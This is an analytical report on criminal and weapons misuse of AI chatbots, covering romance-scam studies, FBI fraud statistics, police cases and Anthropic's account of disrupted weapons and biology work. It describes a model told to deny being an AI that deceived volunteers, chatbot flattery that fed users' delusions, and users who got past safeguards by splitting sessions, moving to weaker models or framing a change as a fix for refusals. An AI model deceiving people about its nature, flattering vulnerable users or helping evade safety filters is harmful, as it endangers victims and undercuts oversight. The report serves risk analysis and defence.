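From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked the people they interviewed about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, translated their own messages into languages they did not speak, or had the model rewrite a rough draft in the style of, say, a wealthy professional.

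Nobody reported a scam that a model ran from beginning to end. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. They also said syndicates trusted only their most skilled people with the final stage, where a mistake could waste weeks of work.

If models took over the first two stages, the remaining 13% of staff could handle almost eight times as many victims by the working-hours formula, provided the final stage did not become a bottleneck. Cheaper conversation could also change who becomes a victim. Scammers now drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply, because each target takes weeks of staff time. If that time cost almost nothing, it would be profitable to keep talking to them too.

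Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the trust-building. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was a program, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that added typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. Participants trusted the program more. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the program and 18% for the human.

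Those percentages represent ten people who complied with the program and four who complied with the human. Every participant dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people complied with only one. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the program, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of the four did, it would arise about 18% of the time. The partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, which may explain part of the gap.

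Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas, so they would probably have been stronger competition than the university employees. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The study is good evidence that a model can pass as a human friend for a week, but weaker evidence that it would out-earn a professional scammer.

Participants praised the program's attention, and one called it "a very good listener". It could not have won by the volume of its arguments, as the models did against the debaters, because its instructions limited it to short, informal messages. Patience may therefore help a scammer as much as information helps a campaigner, and a model can be patient with thousands of people at once.

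### How a loss comes to be labelled AI-related

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The report has a section on AI for the first time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FBI labelled 22,364 of about a million complaints "AI related", and these accounted for $893 million of the losses, or 4.3%.

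The label means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. The total can therefore include people who wrongly suspect that a caller used a cloned voice, and it usually omits people who spent three months reading messages polished with ChatGPT, because they have no way of knowing it was used.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses labelled AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
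| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to get a payment) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other abuse of personal trust | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

The AI-related losses listed for each type of crime add up to about $798 million of the $893 million, so some of these shares may be slightly too low.

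The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The figures alone do not prove this, because the gap would be the same if most investment fraudsters used no AI.

The interviews by Gressel and colleagues are better evidence for the FBI's view. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion of the losses, and the FBI attributes it largely to organised groups in South-East Asia that use trafficked workers. Every recent insider interviewed from this kind of operation described using ChatGPT daily. If that is typical, language models were involved in up to a third of all reported losses.

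The use of AI models in a fraud does not show how much they added to the losses. A gang that translated its messages with ChatGPT might have stolen nearly as much with an ordinary translation program.

AI-related complaints also involve larger sums, about $40,000 on average compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the gap exists because investment fraud, in which the average victim loses more than $100,000, makes up about a fifth of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. The gap therefore need not mean that AI makes fraud more lucrative.

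The annual totals also cannot show a trend in AI-enabled fraud, because the FBI did not record the AI label in earlier years. Reported losses among people aged 60 and over rose by 59% in 2025, to $7.7 billion, while their complaints rose by 37%, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to the larger losses. Many victims never report a fraud, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, says the totals probably represent only a fraction of the real damage.

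### The same email for marketing and fraud

Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model cannot distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one also appears in an earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Its example is an email about a project deadline that asks the recipient to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model writes the email without access to it. A developer could make the model useless to phishers only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

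They make the same argument about political deception. Research they cite found that true but misleading posts on social media did about 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones. An operator could therefore make use of even a model that never wrote a false sentence, by asking it for an accurate summary of a news story and adding the misleading context himself.

The essay allows some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the purpose, so a model should always refuse to make them. Many developers also refuse to generate any nude images, since a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. That restriction burdens honest users much less than a ban on writing emails would, so the argument depends on how much honest work a blanket refusal would prevent.

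The romance-scam study supports the argument in one respect. Gressel and colleagues ran scam conversations through three widely used filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters flagged none of the conversations. A scammer's question about someone's day looks the same as a friend's when each message is read on its own.

An operator who automates a whole scam has to reveal more than a phisher does. The instructions in the experiment included a false life story, a plan for each day and an order never to admit to being an AI. That last order overrode the models' training to disclose what they were. Few honest uses require a program to deceive someone who sincerely asks whether it is human, so developers could make models refuse such orders more firmly with little effect on honest users. This would not stop workers who copy replies out of ChatGPT by hand, or operators who run open-weight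 models.

Companies can also examine a whole account instead of judging each request alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can review hundreds of requests together and use an actual attack as evidence of intent. An account used to tell the same invented life story to 40 people looks suspicious even if every message is friendly.

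Defences outside the model can also limit the damage. The FBI credits Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024.

### Harm without a hostile operator

Some people come to harm through a chatbot that nobody is using against them. In lawsuits and news reports, families have described relatives who talked to a chatbot for weeks and became convinced of a delusion it kept endorsing, or who discussed suicide with it before they died.

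These cases are closer to misalignment in the broad sense, which includes unwanted habits. Training that rewards replies people like can teach a model to flatter and agree, and no developer wants it to do that with someone who is losing touch with reality. "Misuse" is the wrong word because it requires someone who intends harm, and here the user wanted companionship or answers while the company wanted a satisfied customer. Classic misalignment, in which a system pursues its own goal against human wishes, does not fit either. A chatbot can agree with one message after another without any goal beyond the next reply, and the user may welcome the agreement at the time.

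The qualities that helped the program in the romance-scam study could also cause trouble without a scammer. Participants sent it most of their messages, and one described its company as "almost addictive". Someone lonelier than those volunteers, in a conversation with no end date, might come to depend on it.

The marketing-email argument is much weaker here. Narayanan and Kapoor treat overreliance on faulty legal or medical advice as a separate problem from misuse, and think it makes sense to study models to address it. Studying models also makes sense for delusion and self-harm, because most of the warning signs appear in the conversation. Developers can test how a model responds as a simulated user grows more confused over a hundred messages and train it to respond better.

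It is hard to tell how often chatbots cause such harm, because hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week and some would have become ill or suicidal anyway. Even when a family's account of a death includes what the chatbot wrote, it can seldom establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

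## Recorded attempts to use AI models for attacks

Police and courts face a similar problem when an attacker has consulted a chatbot. They can read the replies on his phone, but they can't observe how he would have planned the attack without them. Investigators can still ask who wanted the harm, who did the planning, what the model contributed, whether a web search would have worked as well, and what happened.

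### Chatbots in police and court records

The oldest prominent case predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II and had discussed the plan with an AI companion called Sarai, which he regarded as his girlfriend. The court heard that its replies had encouraged him, and he pleaded guilty to treason. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that the case has drawn the attention of counterterrorism analysts. The case is an exception to the earlier assumption that a chatbot adds nothing to a person's intent. Chail had the idea himself, but a companion that approves of a plan may help a wavering person go through with it.

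On 1 January 2025, a soldier in the US Army's special forces blew up a rented vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, and the sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. The soldier had years of military training, so he is a poor example of a novice made dangerous by a chatbot.

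In May 2025, a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four other people. Federal investigators wrote in a criminal complaint against his alleged supplier that the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives. They also alleged that the supplier had shipped him the main ingredient and stayed at his home for about two weeks, where they experimented together. If so, the bomber had a human partner who could help him much more than a chatbot could. The supplier died in custody that June, so no court tested the allegations.

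A suspected plot in India involved ricin, a poison found in castor seeds. In November 2025, officers stopped a doctor from Hyderabad at a toll plaza and found illegal weapons and four litres of castor oil in his car. India's National Investigation Agency has charged him and two other men, according to South First's *NIA files charges against three including Hyderabad doctor over bioterrorism conspiracy*. The agency alleges that he had turned his home into a secret laboratory, and that his handler had promised to make him the Islamic State's leader in South Asia.

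Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), a private firm's assessment, reports that the doctor followed detailed instructions from this handler and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. The handler therefore supplied the method and much of the motive, and the doctor used the chatbot for research he was also doing with search engines.

The most recent of these cases is also the least certain. OECD's *AI Chatbot Used to Plan and Execute Triple Murder in Bengaluru* (2026), an automatically generated entry in its AI incident database, describes a couple accused of killing three family members. Over six months, they allegedly asked a chatbot about killing, disposing of bodies and erasing evidence. The entry's conclusion that the chatbot directly contributed to the deaths is too confident, because the police were still requesting the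 chatbot's logs and people can commit such murders without expert advice.

| Case | Who had the intent and did the planning | What the model supplied | Would a web search have served? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor, 2021 | The attacker | Company and encouragement | No | Arrest before anyone was hurt |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | The attacker, a trained soldier | Answers about explosives and ammunition | Probably | Attacker dead, seven people with minor injuries |
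| Palm Springs, May 2025 | The bomber, allegedly with a partner's help | Answers about explosives | Probably | Bomber dead, four people injured |
| Gujarat, November 2025 | Allegedly the handler and the doctor | Research on materials and suppliers | Probably, since he used search engines too | Arrests before an attack |
| Bengaluru, July 2026 | Allegedly the couple | Advice on killing and concealment | Unclear without the logs | Three people dead |

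The most distinctive contribution by a chatbot was emotional and came in the Windsor case. In the other four cases, a chatbot answered questions for people who already had a plan or a grievance, and most of the harm needed little specialised knowledge.

### Rockets, drones and export controls

A company that runs a model can sometimes detect an attempt while it is under way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides cyber operations and scams, it covers six cases of work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

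The group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and another family of missiles. Its members used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer and stabilise the weapons. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They hid their purpose and split the project across many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

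The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot* describes the effort as apparently the work of the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran. Anthropic refers only to a group of "threat actors".

The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed. Within hours, its members returned to Claude to ask why. A search engine could have found a textbook on flight control but could not have examined their software for the fault. The Yemen case is therefore better evidence of uplift than any of the police cases, although Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

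The group already had the intent, hardware and engineering skill, so it gained mostly labour from the model. Anthropic says that in all four cases of weapons development, the people involved had access to the hardware and knew how to use it. Closing the accounts cut off that labour, but the Yemeni group had already built a simulation program that runs offline without Claude.

In Russia, a small team that was probably freelance used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. A language model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team had loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards and run the rest in simulation. If the swarm worked as designed, people would choose the mission and launch the drones but have no part in the decision to kill. The operator would still be responsible for the attack but would have less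 chance to call it off.

In the other Russian case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods despite export controls. Each of these requests looked like ordinary office work, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often cannot recognise harm from a single message. But the manager also had Claude help write briefings to his director that openly described the scheme as a way around the controls. The account as a whole gave much better evidence of his purpose than any one request.

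### Five biology cases

The biology cases are harder to judge. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries. All five cases involve dual-use research, which could help produce either a treatment or a weapon.

| Research | What the model supplied | How the safeguards worked |
|---|---|---|
| Changing chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, so that it spreads more easily and evades immunity | Nothing on the blocked grant application, but later some editing of research documents | Blocked the application, but users could reach other models |
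| Adapting a highly lethal bird flu virus to mammals | Data analysis, study design and editing | Confined the work to two weaker models |
| Studying how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | A complete grant application | Did not block it |
| Cataloguing animal venoms and designing new molecules from them, mainly as medicines | Help building the catalogue and the design software | Did little to impede it |
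| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Design work and progress reports | Did little to impede it |

The chikungunya application raised suspicion partly because a military institute was to do the work. It reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and got Claude to write much of the code by describing the change as a fix for excessive refusals.

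The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical and that a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. This may shorten the project only slightly. If a project takes three years and the application would have taken a month, the model saves less than 3% of the total time. But a better application might win funding that a weaker one would not, and a laboratory that can write ten applications in a day can propose many more ideas to funders. The project's stated aim was to find a gene whose removal weakens the virus, but the same knowledge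 could help someone who wanted to preserve or transfer that gene's effect.

It is also unclear who, if anyone, intended harm. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist in such a programme could ask Claude honest questions while his superiors, who never used the model, planned a weapon. Nothing in his messages would reveal the plan. The scientist who redesigned toxins did tell Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, which is suspicious, but scientists also keep details vague to protect unpublished results.

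Some press coverage overstated the evidence. The Times of Israel reported that Anthropic had thwarted efforts to create a biological weapon. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* was more careful, though "blocked" is still too strong for three of the five cases. Anthropic reads the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. In one 30-day search of activity linked to such institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

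### Skilled users and beginners

Most of the people in the weapons and biology cases were already competent before they used AI models. This fits the view of Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, that AI amplifies existing expertise. The Yemeni engineers knew which parts of a missile they needed software for, and the virologists could judge whether a draft experiment made sense. The novices in the virology trials often could not recognise a wrong answer.

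However, the cases would look much the same if beginners were also gaining a lot from AI. Anthropic designed its biological filter to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. If the filter works, it stops a novice within the first few questions, which leaves little for a case study. The report covers the cases Anthropic considers most notable and novel, which favours long, ambitious projects by capable people. The company also observes that users who openly state malicious aims are often unsophisticated, so a clumsy beginner is easier to catch than a careful expert.

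Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, worries more about people with little skill. In his annual speech in October 2026, he said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. He gave the most weight to the danger of biological weapons, which he described as "not yet realised". According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he added afterwards that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might become more capable if the safeguards failed. He said that many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons since the 11 September attacks but have not found them easy to get.

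McCallum also warned that AI could produce pathogens nobody has seen before. This danger would probably come first from people with training and a laboratory, so it resembles the biology cases more than his worry about beginners.

An intelligence service can follow a suspect across several companies' models, which none of the companies can do. But MI5's head, Ken McCallum, gave no details of how the terrorists used AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made them more dangerous or only saved them a little time. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reports that MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to separate real threats from exaggerated ones.

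The West Point article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds that models make terrorists' propaganda and research faster, but that there is little evidence so far of new capabilities. It argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA made bomb timers out of a Swiss device that reminded motorists when their parking would expire. Al-Qaida, by contrast, invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons but never showed that it could use them in a serious operation.

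The article also warns that money spent on hypothetical AI catastrophes is not available for more likely threats. This is a reasonable argument about bombings and shootings, for which attackers already have simpler methods that work, but it is less persuasive about biological weapons. Al-Qaida had no patient adviser to ask what had gone wrong, so its failure doesn't show how well a similar group would do with one. McCallum agrees with the article about the past, but he is asking what happens if the obstacle that stopped those groups gets smaller.

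### Inferring uplift from cases

Chatbots are now so common that many attackers will have used one whether or not it helped them. If half of all adults used chatbots and attackers used them at the same rate, police who searched the phones of 100 attackers would find about 50 chatbot users, even if the chatbots had made no difference.

Companies' reports depend on how much each company can see. If *A* is the number of harmful attempts, *s* is the share that use one company's models and *d* is the share of those that it detects, the company will find

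*A* × *s* × *d*

attempts. With invented values of 1,000 attempts, a quarter of them on the company's models and a detection rate of 2%, it would find five. If it doubled its detection rate, it would find ten, and the public might think that misuse had doubled. If would-be attackers moved to open-weight models, *s* would fall and the company would report less misuse although there was just as much of it.

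Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no other private company has published evidence that people may have misused its platform to develop biological weapons. The public record of such cases therefore comes almost entirely from one company, which chose what to disclose. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to look vigilant, since it planned to go public that autumn. The biology section of its report ends by arguing that only verified users should get the strongest biology models, a policy that would also suit companies able to run such checks. None of this means the cases are false, but outsiders cannot inspect the logs to verify them.

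Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, fewer people may have had access to them, or the people who misused them may have hidden it better.

How users respond to a ban can give some evidence of a model's value. The operator of the chikungunya platform opened new accounts within days, and the bird flu researcher used two weaker models rather than do without, which suggests that both found the models useful. However, a scientist might do the same for a tool that only saves him time on grant applications, so this behaviour does not show that the research depended on a model. A better test would be whether a project slows down after its members lose access to every model, but investigators can seldom observe that.

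If successful attacks are rare, uplift would take a long time to detect even with a complete list of attacks. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, and the perpetrators generally produced a crude, impure toxin. Suppose each plot had a 1% chance of causing mass casualties and AI doubled it to 2%. At the past rate of less than one plot a year, the next 40 plots would take more than 40 years, and there would still be about a 45% chance that none caused mass casualties, compared with 67% without AI.
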